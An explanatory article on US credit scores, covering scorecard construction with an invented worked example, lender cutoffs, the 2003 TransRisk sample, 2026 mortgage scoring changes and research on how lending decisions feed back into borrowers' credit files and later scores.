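# Credit scores in lending: how loan decisions feed back into borrowers' credit records

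## How credit scores are built and used to allocate loans

A credit score is a number that ranks people by their predicted chance of falling seriously behind on a debt. A statistical model computes it from a person's credit file, which is a credit bureau's record of that person's accounts, balances, payments, collections and loan applications. Lenders use scores to decide who gets a loan, how much they can borrow and at what price. In the United States, lenders use them for credit cards, car loans and mortgages.

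Credit scores influence loan decisions, and those decisions affect later scores. When a lender grants a loan, the loan and its repayments go into the borrower's credit file, which is used to calculate the next score. A refusal also leaves a trace, because the file shows an application with no new account after it. Understanding how this feedback affects borrowers and the score's value as a measurement requires knowing what the file contains, what the score predicts and how lenders use it to decide on loans.

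### The credit file

Lenders supply most of the data in credit files, though for most kinds of credit no law requires them to. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main federal statute on credit reporting, requires whatever a lender reports to be accurate but lets the lender report to all three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion), to one, or to none. Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (2023) write in *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* that tens of thousands of firms send records roughly once a month, in a standard industry format, and that the files cover about nine in ten American adults.

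For each account, the file shows the type of debt, the opening date, the balance, the credit limit or original loan amount, and monthly payment codes going back two to seven years. The codes range from "current" through 30, 60, 90 and 120 days late to outcomes such as repossession, foreclosure or charge-off (the lender has written off the debt). The file also lists unpaid bills, many of them medical, that collection agencies report, and bankruptcies from court records. The bureau also records who has looked at the file. An application for credit usually produces a "hard" inquiry, which lowers the score slightly, while a check by an employer or the consumer produces a "soft" inquiry, which has no effect. The bureau must remove most negative entries after seven years, though some bankruptcies stay for ten.

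Credit files omit income, savings, the interest rates on loans, most payday loans and money borrowed from relatives. Gibbs and colleagues cite a study of bankruptcy filers in which 7.4% of total debt did not appear in one bureau's files. They also cite a 2012 Federal Trade Commission estimate that 5% of consumers had errors serious enough to damage their access to credit. Some people have a thin file, one with few or short-lived accounts, which makes a score imprecise or impossible to compute. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) quoted industry estimates that 35 to 50 million people had no file or one too thin for a conventional score.

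### What the scores predict

FICO scores come from the Fair Isaac Corporation, which introduced its first credit score in 1958 and the widely used FICO score in 1989. VantageScore comes from a joint venture that the three bureaus set up in 2006 to compete with FICO. TransRisk is TransUnion's own score, designed for managing existing accounts. Much of the research on fairness in lending uses TransRisk data.

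Each name refers to a family of scores. Fair Isaac sells versions for credit card lenders and for auto lenders, and lenders keep using older versions for years after newer ones appear. One person can have dozens of scores on the same day, partly because the models differ and the three bureaus hold different records.

FICO and VantageScore scores typically predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days or more behind on a payment within the next 24 months. That definition doesn't specify which debts count, and default rates vary greatly depending on the choice. The Federal Reserve Board applied five definitions of default to the same people over 18 months. About 28% of them had at least one account go bad or acquired a new collection or public record, but only 3.4% of their newly opened accounts went bad, after staff excluded types of account that tend to appear in credit files only when something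 has gone wrong. A default probability attached to a score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which debts it covers.

Fair Isaac publishes approximate weights for the inputs to its FICO score. Payment history accounts for about 35% of the score's predictive power, amounts owed for about 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of account types for 10% each. The amounts owed category includes utilisation, the share of a borrower's credit card limits that is in use. These weights are averages for the general population and differ for people with short credit histories.

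The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Federal Reserve's Regulation B bar the use of race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and marital status in credit scoring, and restrict the use of age. Standard scores also leave out income, occupation and assets, mostly because the scores draw only on the credit file. Gibbs and colleagues point to two consequences. A missed payment counts the same whether it resulted from a mass layoff or carelessness, and people may need credit to build credit, so a history of exclusion can persist through the score.

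### How a scorecard works

A model builder starts with a large sample of credit files from one date, looks at the same people 18 to 24 months later, and labels each person good or bad according to what happened in between. Under an old rule of thumb, the sample should include at least 1,500 bads. The builder then turns each file into "characteristics", such as the number of late payments or the age of the oldest account, and divides each characteristic into ranges. A typical model uses eight to fifteen of several hundred candidate characteristics.

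The usual statistical tool is logistic regression. It models the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a sum:

ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + bₖzₖ

Here ρ is the repayment probability, each z equals 1 if the file falls in a particular range and 0 otherwise, and the b's are weights that the regression estimates from the sample. The builder checks the fitted model on files not used in the estimation, then rescales the log-odds to a convenient range, commonly 300 to 850. Because this rescaling is linear, each range of each characteristic is worth a fixed number of points, and anyone with the table of points can add up a score by hand.

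The table below is an invented scorecard with four characteristics. Its scale is score = 500 + 60 × log-odds.

| Characteristic | Range | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | everyone | 1.6 | 596 |
| Worst late payment, past two years | none | +0.9 | +54 |
| | 30–89 days | 0 | 0 |
| | 90 days or more | −1.4 | −84 |
| Utilisation | below 50% | +0.6 | +36 |
| | 50–90% | 0 | 0 |
| | above 90% | −0.7 | −42 |
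| Age of oldest account | under 3 years | −0.3 | −18 |
| | 3–7 years | +0.2 | +12 |
| | 8 years or more | +0.5 | +30 |
| Hard inquiries, past year | none | +0.2 | +12 |
| | 1–2 | 0 | 0 |
| | 3 or more | −0.4 | −24 |

A hypothetical borrower owes $3,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit, made one car payment 40 days late last year, opened a first account four years ago and has applied for credit twice in the past twelve months. The weights for this record sum to 1.8, so the odds of repayment are e^1.8, or about 6 to 1. This gives a repayment probability of 85.8% and a score of 608.

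If the borrower pays the card down to $2,000, utilisation drops below 50%, the score rises by 36 points to 644, and the predicted default risk falls from 14.2% to 8.3%. For someone with no late payments, no inquiries and a ten-year history, the same 36 points would raise the score from 692 to 728 but reduce the risk only from 3.9% to 2.2%. A fixed number of points always multiplies the odds of default by the same factor, so it changes the risk by more percentage points at the bottom of the scale than at the top.

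Commercial models also divide people into groups and fit a separate scorecard to each. In 2007 the Classic FICO model had ten scorecards. The Federal Reserve Board built its own model with three, one for thin files (two accounts or fewer), one for longer files with a serious blemish and one for longer files without a serious blemish. Within 18 months, 34.8% of people in the first group went bad, compared with 64.7% in the second and 7.4% in the third.

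Machine-learned underwriting models don't have to score each factor separately and add up the points. High utilisation may be alarming in a one-year-old file but harmless in a twenty-year-old one, and a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees can fit such interactions without anyone specifying them in advance. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, measured the gain in accuracy. Using an Experian panel of a million households from 2004 to 2015, they gave a combined neural network and tree model 79 variables from the credit file to predict the standard outcome, falling 90 days late within two years. They trained it on one quarter's data and tested it on the quarter two years later. Their model had an average AUC of about 91%, against about 85% for a widely used conventional score. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen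 non-defaulter; random guessing gives 50%.) The conventional score also did notably worse during the 2007–2009 crisis, while the new model's accuracy held steady.

Albanesi and Vamossy also report that the conventional score puts 41% of consumers in the wrong risk category. That figure depends on their own model, which they used to define the right category because nobody can observe an individual's true default probability. Default rates within each of the model's categories did come within five percentage points of its predictions. Albanesi and Vamossy also note that commercial scores may have to follow rules that their model did not, such as never raising a score because of a worse entry in the file. Some of the accuracy gap may come from keeping scores explainable.

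### From score to loan

A score becomes a decision once a lender attaches money to it. Suppose the lender earns G if the borrower repays and loses L if the borrower defaults. Write ρ(x) for the repayment probability of someone with score x. The expected profit on the loan is

ρ(x) × G − (1 − ρ(x)) × L

and it equals zero when

ρ* = L / (G + L).

This is the break-even point, and a lender that cares only about profit lends only to applicants above it. Equivalently, it lends when the odds of repayment exceed L/G. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment needs ρ above 80%, and one that loses ten times as much needs about 91%. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), a study of how lending rules alter later scores, uses these two ratios in its simulations. On the invented scorecard, they correspond to cutoffs of 583 and 638. The first lender would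 approve the borrower with 608 points, while the second would do so only after the borrower paid $1,000 off the card.

The formula can also be run backwards, to infer from a lender's cutoff how much a default costs relative to what a repayment earns. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which introduced the fairness rule of the same name, uses a cutoff of 620, common for prime-rate loans. In its data, 82% of people at that score did not default on any account. If a lender breaks even at 620, a default must cost 82/18, or about 4.6 times, what a repayment earns. But the paper also reports that people at that score default on only about 2% of individual new loans, which would imply a ratio of 98/2, or 49. The smaller ratios in this literature are useful for showing how the formula behaves, but should not be taken as estimates of real lenders' costs.

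According to the Federal Reserve Board, lenders more often tie ranges of scores to interest rates than apply a yes-or-no cutoff. They do this through "rate sheets", grids that combine the score with another factor, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The break-even condition explains why the rate depends on the score. To break even, the lender needs to earn G = L × (1 − ρ)/ρ from each borrower who repays. If a default costs $4,000, that is about $661 at a score of 608 and $363 at 644. This calculation assumes that the price the lender charges doesn't affect the borrower's risk.

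Third, card lenders use the score to set a credit limit when an account opens, and they revise the limit as the score changes, because it caps what they can lose. A lender that accepts an expected loss of $500 per customer, and assumes defaulters borrow up to their limit and repay nothing, would offer a limit of about $3,500 at a score of 608 and about $6,000 at 644.

There is no universal cutoff because lenders accept different levels of risk and rarely rely on the score alone. The score is useful because outcomes differ widely between low and high scorers. According to Fair Isaac's figures in the 2007 report, about 40% of new accounts went bad among people with FICO scores below 520, compared with fewer than 1% among those with scores of 760 or above.

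### Ranking accuracy and calibration

Ranking accuracy, one of two separate ways to judge a credit score, is how well the score places future defaulters below everyone else. It can be measured by AUC or by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which the credit industry favours. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap, across all possible cutoffs, between the share of defaulters who score below the cutoff and the share of non-defaulters who do. It ranges from 0 for a useless score to 100 for a perfect one. The Federal Reserve's model reached 73, in line with commercial scores.

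In fairness research, a score is calibrated if people with the same score default at the same rate, whatever their group. In symbols, P(default | score = x, group = a) is the same for every group a. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* calls this property "matching conditional frequencies". A score can rank people well within each of two groups without being calibrated, because a score of 650 might correspond to a 10% default rate in one group and 20% in the other. Calibration doesn't guarantee accurate ranking either. If two groups default at the same rate, giving everyone the same score is calibrated, but a lender can't use that score to tell who is more likely to default.

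Statisticians call a model calibrated when its stated probabilities match the default rates that follow. A credit score does not guarantee a particular default rate. In a recession, more people default at every score while the order of borrowers by risk stays roughly the same, so Gibbs and colleagues treat the score as a ranking. In its 2007 report, the Federal Reserve Board found that scores ranked risk correctly within every major demographic group, though default rates at equal scores differed somewhat between groups.

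### The 2003 TransRisk sample

That report also produced the data used in much of the later theory. Congress had ordered the study in a 2003 statute. The Federal Reserve obtained TransUnion's complete files, with names removed, for a random national sample of 301,536 people as of 30 June 2003, and then their updated files as of 31 December 2004. The 301,536 figure is the number of people, though later papers often give it as the number of scores. About a fifth of these people had neither a TransRisk score nor a VantageScore, mostly because they lacked active accounts, and the main analysis used the 232,467 who had both.

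Default meant being 90 days or more late on at least one account, or an equivalent such as repossession, bankruptcy or a new collection entry. The fairness papers give the period for measuring default as 18 to 24 months, which is customary in the industry, but the Federal Reserve used 18 months. They also tend to call the data "FICO scores", although the scores are TransRisk, a different company's product.

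Researchers still use the sample because it links race, score and later default. Such data are scarce because credit files do not record race and lenders may not score on it. To add race, the Federal Reserve had the Social Security Administration match the sample to applications for Social Security cards, and almost 80% matched. Before 1981 the form offered only "white", "black" and "other", so a statistical model filled in the finer categories for people who had applied only in those years. The published results include the distribution of scores for each racial group and the group's default rate at each score. With these and the group sizes, a researcher can compare lending thresholds without signing a confidentiality agreement. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* used the results in 2016 and *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* in 2018. *Fair Sequential Selection Using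 Supervised Learning Models* (2021), which studies lenders who consider applicants one at a time, drew on the same source for 133,165 white and 18,274 black applicants.

Curves for whole groups do not show who applied for a loan, who got one or on what terms, and they do not link a person's score in 2003 to the same person's score in 2004. The Federal Reserve had both scores but published only summaries of the changes. Anyone who wants to simulate a loan's effect on a later score therefore has to assume the size of that effect. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* assumes a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default. The default curve is also limited for this purpose because it describes how people fared on all the debts they had, rather than how they would have fared on one more loan.

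The data are also old, with a window that closed before the 2007–2009 crisis. Since 2013 the bureaus have sold "trended" data, which show how balances and utilisation moved over the previous two years, whereas older data gave only the latest snapshot. In the 2003 sample, according to the Federal Reserve Board, 36.5% of people had a collection entry and 11.6% had nothing else in their file. Under a newer reporting rule, the bureaus have left out unpaid medical collections of $500 or less since April 2023. The same score therefore summarises different records in 2003 and today, and the old data can't show whether it still corresponds to the same default rate.

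### Scores in use in late 2026

The choice of credit score is now changing fastest in mortgage lending. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders and package them into securities, recommended FICO scores in the mid-1990s, and a version now called Classic FICO became the standard. In April 2026 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, announced that the two companies would also accept VantageScore 4.0. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, followed. The trade reporter Liezel Once (2026), in *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules*, called VantageScore 4.0 the first new model in that part of the market in decades. It can score someone with one month of credit history, while Classic FICO needs six, so it covers more thin-file borrowers but with less evidence about each.

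The rollout began in May with a limited set of lenders, and the regulator opened it to all lenders in September, according to Once (2026), in *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have also aligned their pricing for loans scored under the two models, according to Sinnock (2026), in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*. Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*, reported that 37% of the applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system in September included a VantageScore 4.0. The score's share of completed business is smaller. In mid-October VantageScore put it at just over 9% of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac securitizations since May, and by the end of November Rodriguez (2026), in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*, put it above 20%. Many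 lenders are still holding back. An executive at a New York mortgage firm told Once in October that the firm would stay with FICO, which she considered more conservative, until someone forced it to change.

Fair Isaac's newer model is FICO 10T, where the T stands for trended data. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac has set September 2028 as the target for completing the model's phased rollout at the two companies (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). The Federal Housing Administration is moving towards adopting it in 2027. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have released historical FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 data for roughly 2013 to 2025 so that lenders and investors can test the new models (Nunes, 2026, *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*).

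VantageScore 5.0 went on sale for non-mortgage lending through all three bureaus in July 2026. Wolak (2026) reported in *VantageScore 5.0 launches as new tri-bureau credit score* that its makers built it on consumer credit data from after 2020 and claim it predicts up to 9% better for car loans and unsecured lending than VantageScore 3.0, a model two generations older. Under the pandemic relief law of 2020, lenders that let a borrower postpone payments had to keep reporting the account as current if it had been current before. Gibbs and colleagues warn that this makes delinquency figures from March 2020 to August 2023 unreliable. A model fitted to those years would count some borrowers as good payers because their lenders had let them postpone payments.

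## How a lending decision changes a borrower's credit file

A lending decision can change a borrower's ability to repay, the record in the credit file, and the score that a model computes from that record. These don't always change together. Someone who loses a job immediately becomes less able to repay, but the file doesn't show this until a payment is late. When a bank raises a customer's card limit, the file and the score usually change within a month or so, even though the customer's finances haven't changed. A score can also change without any change in the file if the lender switches scoring models.

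### Where a decision feeds back

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sort feedback loops by which part of the decision process each one changes. They describe the process as a chain. A person applies for a loan with some underlying creditworthiness, θ, which nobody can observe directly. The lender sees features x, such as the credit score, and uses a model to predict y, whether the person repays. It approves the loan if the predicted chance of repayment is high enough. A feedback loop exists when the decision at the end of the chain changes something earlier in the chain.

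| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | People who expect a refusal stop applying |
| Individual | Creditworthiness, θ | Payments on a new loan leave less money for other bills |
| Feature | Observed features, x | The score rises after the borrower repays |
| Outcome | The outcome, y | A higher interest rate makes default likelier |
| Machine-learning model | The data that train the next model | The lender sees repayment only from people it approved |

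All five loops can run at once. The classification covers every case that Pagan and colleagues found in 24 papers, though they note that its categories could be subdivided. The individual and feature loops matter most for a single borrower's file.

Pagan and colleagues classify the credit score as a feature because the lender uses it as an input, which puts it in the same category as the credit file. But lenders can look at both, and a bank may react to a new account in the file even if the score has barely changed.

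The classification also links each loop to a kind of bias. The feature loop affects measurement bias, the gap between what the record suggests about someone and what is true of them. The individual loop affects historical bias, where the record is accurate but earlier unfair decisions helped cause what it records. Suppose a lender unfairly refuses someone a loan for a car repair, and the applicant loses their job because they have no working car, then misses payments. The file records the missed payments accurately, but the refusal helped cause them.

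Feedback can also make a record more accurate. Pagan and colleagues simulated a video recommender with two groups of users whose average interest in a video was the same, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The initial records understated the second group's interest by 0.2, but new clicks corrected this error within 50,000 steps. A first loan can similarly correct a thin file that understates a borrower's reliability, but only if a lender grants the loan.

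### How each decision reaches the file

When a borrower takes out a loan and repays it, the lender first reports a new account. This can lower the score at first, because scores take account of new credit and the length of the credit history. Then the balance falls, and each month of on-time payment adds a "current" code to the file. The account stays in the file for seven to ten years after the loan is paid off, according to *Immigration and Credit in America* (Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins, 2025), a study of how newcomers enter the credit system. How much repayment helps depends on what was already in the file. On the invented scorecard, a borrower with no late payments already has the full 54 points for punctuality and gains nothing from another punctual year, while a borrower with an empty file gains a history that a model can score.

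On a loan that ends in default, the payment codes worsen month by month, and a charge-off or collection entry may follow. On the invented scorecard, a first 90-day delinquency lowers the score of a borrower with a clean record by 138 points. The scorecard counts the delinquency for two years, but the entry can stay in the file for seven.

A refusal appears in the file only as a hard inquiry with no new account after it. Approved applicants have the inquiry too. Bureaus normally keep it for two years, and FICO scores count it for one. In *Winners and Losers of Marketplace Lending*, Chava, Paradkar and Zhang used inquiries with no new account to identify unsuccessful bank applicants, but note that this method can't distinguish people the bank refused from people who turned down its offer. In the quarter of the application, these people's scores fell by 0.78%, or about five points. The inquiry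 can't account for the whole drop, because their card balances also rose by almost 5% in that quarter.

The larger harm from a refusal is that the applicant's file gains no payment history from the loan. This matters little to someone with several open accounts, which keep adding payment codes every month, but for someone with none, a refusal leaves the file almost as empty as before.

A lender can change a borrower's utilisation by changing their card limit, even if the balance stays the same. A $4,000 balance is 80% of a $5,000 limit. Raising the limit to $8,500 lowers utilisation to 47% and adds 36 points on the invented scorecard. Cutting it to $4,200 instead raises utilisation to 95% and deducts 42 points. Unless the score uses trended data, the effect lasts only until the balance or limit changes again.

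In the published version of *Marketplace Lending and Consumer Credit Outcomes*, a study of applicants to the online lender Prosper, Dore and Mach (2019) report that utilisation 10 percentage points lower is associated with a credit score 8 to 15 points higher, holding total debt constant. This is a correlation in credit bureau data, not a test of what happens when a bank changes someone's limit.

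Many people take out a personal loan to pay off their credit cards. Their total debt stays the same, but their score rises because some of the debt has moved from cards, which count towards utilisation, to an instalment loan, which doesn't. The file can also temporarily show less debt than the person has. In *Financial Innovation and Borrowers*, Balyuk (2019) found that Prosper's loans appeared in credit reports two to four months late. During that gap, another lender could see the lower card balance but not the loan that paid it down, and might think the borrower had reduced their total debt.

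Borrowers can cause some of these changes deliberately. Pagan and colleagues give the example of someone who opens several credit lines to look better to lenders, which changes the features used to score them but not their ability to repay. They call this an adversarial feature loop.

### Two borrowers over two years

Suppose Ana and Ben have identical files. Each has a card with a $5,000 limit and a $4,000 balance, no late payments, a first account that is four years old and no recent inquiries. Both apply for a three-year loan of $3,000 to pay down the card. They apply a week apart, on either side of a change in the lender's cutoff, and the lender approves Ana and refuses Ben. The invented scorecard gives them these scores:

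| Point in time | Ana (approved) | Ben (refused) |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | 674 | 674 |
| After the inquiry | 662 | 662 |
| After Ana pays her card down to $1,000 | 698 | 662 |
| After the inquiry is a year old | 710 | 674 |
| At two years, if both card balances stay the same | 710 | 674 |
| At two years, if Ana's card balance is back up to $4,600 | 632 | 674 |
| At two years, if Ana is also 90 days late on a payment | 494 | 674 |

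When Ana uses the loan to pay down her card, her predicted default risk drops from 6.3% to 3.6%, even though she still owes $4,000 in total. She may be slightly better off if the loan is cheaper than the card, but most of the drop occurs because the scorecard doesn't count the debt she moved to the loan.

Ben can also reach 710 without a loan by paying his card balance down below $2,500. Being refused the loan did him little harm because he already had an account building a credit history. If he had applied with no accounts, he would have ended the two years without a credit history for a model to score.

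Ana's bank might also respond to her higher score by raising her card limit to $7,000. A balance of $4,600 would then be 66% of the limit, and her score at two years would be 674, the same as Ben's. At 15% interest, she would still owe about $1,150 on the loan, so the scorecard would rate them as equal risks even though she would owe a total of about $5,750 and Ben would owe $4,000.

### Evidence from online lending platforms

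Chava, Paradkar and Zhang found something similar to Ana's story when they studied a large American marketplace lender, an online platform where investors fund personal loans. They used a credit bureau's files to identify about one million people who took out a single loan there between 2011 and 2016. These borrowers had an average credit score of about 656 and used about 70% of their credit card limits, compared with a national average of 30%.

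Chava and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the loan by matching borrowers to neighbours in the same postal area who had the same credit scores, card balances and utilisation in each of the three months before the loan. They also matched on other debts and income. Some of the neighbours had applied to a bank without getting a loan, and others had taken out a similar bank loan.

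In the quarter of the loan, the platform borrowers' scores rose by 21 points relative to the unsuccessful bank applicants and by 14 points relative to the bank borrowers. Chava and colleagues also compared the platform borrowers' scores with their earlier scores, and found a rise of 19 points in the first quarter, about half as much in the next, and no detectable difference three quarters after the loan. By then the borrowers had run their card balances back up, and they still had the loan to repay.

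About two years after the loan, platform borrowers were 96% more likely to be in default on a credit card than unsuccessful bank applicants (a gap of 1.96 percentage points) and 65% more likely than bank borrowers (1.31 points). Card default had risen by about two points among the unsuccessful applicants and about four among the platform borrowers, so most people in both groups kept paying. Defaults on the platform loans hardly rose.

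Two studies of Prosper borrowers found no such increase:

| Study | Comparison group | Score soon after the loan | Later delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chava and colleagues | Unsuccessful bank applicants | 21 points higher | Card default 96% likelier after about two years |
| Chava and colleagues | Bank borrowers | 14 points higher | Card default 65% likelier after about two years |
| Dore and Mach | Prosper applicants who didn't borrow | 13 points higher | 11% lower after one year, 14% lower after three |
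| Balyuk | Repeat Prosper applicants who didn't get a loan the first time | Little change | No increase, mostly within a year |

The short-term rise in scores is the firmer finding. It appears in two separate credit bureau datasets, and the fall in utilisation alone can account for it. In the study by Chava and colleagues, utilisation fell by about 18 percentage points. Dore and Mach's estimate implies that scores should rise by 14 to 27 points with a fall of that size, and they rose by 19. Balyuk had scores only in broad bands, so she could easily have missed a change this small.

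The disagreement over default is mainly about the comparison group. People may apply to an online platform because they expect financial trouble that their credit files don't yet show. If so, they would have defaulted more often than their matched neighbours even without the loan. Dore and Mach found signs of this among Prosper applicants, whose delinquency rose sharply after they applied, whether or not they took a loan.

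Chava and colleagues reply that a hidden trait is unlikely to explain both the early improvement and the later defaults. This isn't a strong reply, because anyone who pays down a card gets the early improvement, including habitual overspenders. The researchers also found no increase in job changes, income changes or medical debts after the loan, which makes sudden misfortune a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out overspending.

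Dore and Mach's comparison probably makes the loans look better than they were. Some of their non-borrowers decided against the loan, but others missed out because Prosper couldn't verify something in the application, and the data don't separate the two groups. If the people who failed Prosper's checks were worse risks, borrowers would look more reliable than non-borrowers even if the loan had no effect.

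To get around this problem, Balyuk compared Prosper applicants who just reached the platform's funding threshold with applicants who just missed it. A loan could go ahead only if investors committed at least 70% of the amount requested. This is a better design in principle, but the sample was small and many applications were bunched just above 70%. Her data also covered only people who applied again, usually within a year, and during an economic expansion when few people were defaulting. In the study by Chava and colleagues, platform borrowers at first defaulted less than unsuccessful bank applicants and began to default more only about a year after the loan, so a one-year study could miss most of the harm.

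Timing can't explain Dore and Mach's result, since they followed people for up to three years. Prosper's minimum score of 640 might explain part of it. About a quarter of the borrowers Chava and colleagues studied were subprime, and according to Dore and Mach, those borrowers accounted for the whole increase in default in an earlier version of that study.

The final version, *Impact of marketplace lending on consumers' future borrowing capacities and borrowing outcomes* (Chava, Ganduri and colleagues, 2021), still reports that platform borrowers have lower scores and more defaults in the long run than similar applicants for bank loans. But it concludes that platforms know less about their borrowers than banks do, which suggests that much of the gap comes from who borrows there. The gap is also wider for one-time borrowers than for repeat borrowers, which fits Balyuk's milder results. These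 loans may well have harmed some subprime borrowers, but the 96% figure is too high to treat as the effect of approval.

### Why banks raised card limits after the loan

Balyuk and the first Chava study both found that banks raised card limits for people who had taken out platform loans, but they give conflicting explanations for the increase.

Chava and colleagues think banks raised card limits in response to higher credit scores. Scores were about 32 points higher one month after the loan, and limits rose only in the months that followed. This sequence appeared only among the roughly two-thirds of borrowers who had used the loan to pay down their cards. The limit increases came mostly on existing cards, from banks that had months of data on how these customers spent.

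Balyuk thinks banks treated the loan itself as evidence that another lender had checked and approved the borrower. Among applicants near the 70% line, those who got a loan didn't pay down their cards and their scores didn't rise, yet their limits still went up. Balyuk estimates the increase was at least $14,100, compared with about $1,000 for repeat borrowers in general, but warns against relying on the size of this estimate. The published version, *FinTech Lending and Bank Credit Access for Consumers*, keeps the conclusion that changes in scores cannot fully explain the extra credit.

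Banks may do both. In either case, one lender's approval changes the borrower's file in a way that makes another lender more generous, though the change is little evidence of whether the borrower has become better able to repay.

### An experiment with credit-builder loans

A randomised experiment avoids much of the selection problem. Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organisation, helped run one on credit-builder loans at a credit union in St. Louis in 2014 and 2015, described in IPA's *The Impact of a Credit-Building Loan Product on Credit Scores*. With a credit-builder loan, the lender holds the money in an escrow account and releases it as the borrower makes the payments. The borrower gets no money up front, so the loan's main purpose is to add on-time payments to the credit file.

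The researchers randomly split 1,531 members who were interested in such a loan into two groups. One group could open the loan immediately, and the other first had to take a financial education course. Within 18 months, about 30% of the first group had opened one, compared with 12% of the second. Almost a fifth of the participants had no credit score at the start, and the rest had an average score of 560.

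On average, the loans had no effect on whether people had a score, or on the scores of people who already had one. But scores rose among people with little existing borrowing, by 15 points after six months and 13 after twelve, and fell among people with a lot of existing borrowing, by 17 and 15 points.

In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (2022), Burke, Jamison and colleagues, who ran the experiment, trace the losses to late payments on borrowers' existing loans. One more monthly bill seems to have been too much for them. In the terms of the classification, the loan set off an individual loop as well as a feature loop, because it made people less able to pay their other lenders. About 40% of the credit-builder loans also went delinquent, but little of this appeared in borrowers' credit files, because after 30 days without a payment the credit union used the escrow money to settle the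 balance and closed the account.

Burke and colleagues used machine learning to identify which participants gained and which lost, so the estimates for these two groups are somewhat less reliable than the overall average. The gains are small compared with the 75 points that *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* assumes a borrower gains by repaying a loan, though the experiment's averages include people who fell behind on payments.

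The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported more favourable results in *Targeting credit builder loans* (2020). According to a summary by regreport.info (2020), the bureau found that opening a loan made people 24% more likely to have a credit score, and that scores rose by 60 points more for people without existing debt than for people with it. Going by IPA's figures, that gap was about 30 points. The bureau divided participants by whether they had any debt, while Burke and colleagues looked at how active they were with instalment loans, which may explain some of the difference. By both accounts, the loan works best for people who aren't already repaying another one.

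People who chose to open a loan later had scores 11 points higher than those who didn't, and were 11 percentage points more likely to have a score. Since the loans had no average effect, IPA attributes these differences to borrowers' finances, which were already improving when they signed up. Simply comparing borrowers with non-borrowers would have wrongly suggested that the loan raised scores by 11 points.

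Lenders can learn something useful from a borrower's decision to open a credit-builder loan, but the entries the loan adds to the borrower's credit file may be less useful. In their 2019 working paper, Burke and colleagues report suggestive evidence that the loan made credit scores worse at predicting default in some cases.

### Newcomers with no file

Most immigrants to the United States are good credit risks, but American credit bureaus and lenders generally can't see their foreign credit histories. A person who has repaid debts for twenty years in another country therefore arrives with an empty file.

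Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins studied this with a 10% sample of TransUnion's credit files from 2000 to 2024. The files don't record immigration, but the government issued Social Security numbers in sequence until 2011, so the first five digits show roughly when a person received one. The researchers classified people who got their number at 21 or older as immigrants, about 2.1 million in total. This leaves out immigrants who came as children or have no Social Security number.

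Within a few years of getting a number, immigrants were about as likely as other people to have a credit score. Their first scores were 20 to 35 points higher on average, and they later missed fewer payments and used less of their card limits. They also soon became about as likely to have a credit card, but their limits stayed lower for up to a decade. At 40, those who had arrived in their twenties were still less likely to have ever had a car loan or a mortgage.

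Cookson and colleagues also compared immigrants who were born in the same year but arrived one year apart. Ten years after immigration, the later arrivals were still less likely to have had a car loan or a mortgage. They didn't seem to want credit less, since they had more recent credit inquiries in their twenties. Differences in where people lived didn't explain the gap either.

A short credit history is a plausible explanation. Lenders may hesitate to lend to someone with few accounts even when the score is high, and each refusal or low limit then slows the file's growth. Cookson and colleagues haven't yet tested this against other explanations, and credit files don't directly record savings or immigration status, either of which could affect a mortgage application. The comparison of scores also leaves out newcomers who had no score because no lender had yet given them an account.

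## When a score changes the default risk it predicts

People with low credit scores default more often than people with high ones. One explanation is that scoring models identify people who were already likely to default. Lenders also charge low scorers more and refuse them more often, which could push some of them into default. A score is self-fulfilling if the decisions lenders base on it help bring about the outcome it predicts.

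On the invented scorecard, about 14% of people with 608 points default, compared with 8% of people with 644. An experiment could measure the effect of the score itself by telling lenders that some randomly chosen people with 644 points had scored 608, without changing anything else about them. If 9% of these people then defaulted, the lower score would have caused one of the six percentage points between the groups, and existing differences between borrowers would account for the other five. Lenders don't run this experiment, so researchers look for rules and accidents that change a score or a loan decision without changing the borrower.

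### How a low score could cause default

The simplest way a low score can raise default risk is by making the loan more expensive. If a default costs the lender $4,000, it needs almost $300 more from a borrower with a score of 608 than from one with a score of 644 to break even, and the higher charge makes a missed payment more likely. But people who accept expensive loans may also default more because they were riskier to begin with. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs borrowers who agreed to the same terms and then, by chance, paid different rates.

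Low scorers also get less credit. An unused card limit can cover a car repair or a week without wages, and a borrower who loses it may miss a payment or turn to a costlier lender. Researchers can test whether losing credit causes default by comparing equally risky applicants who got different decisions by luck. If it does, missed payments should follow the loss of credit, and the effect should be smaller for people with savings.

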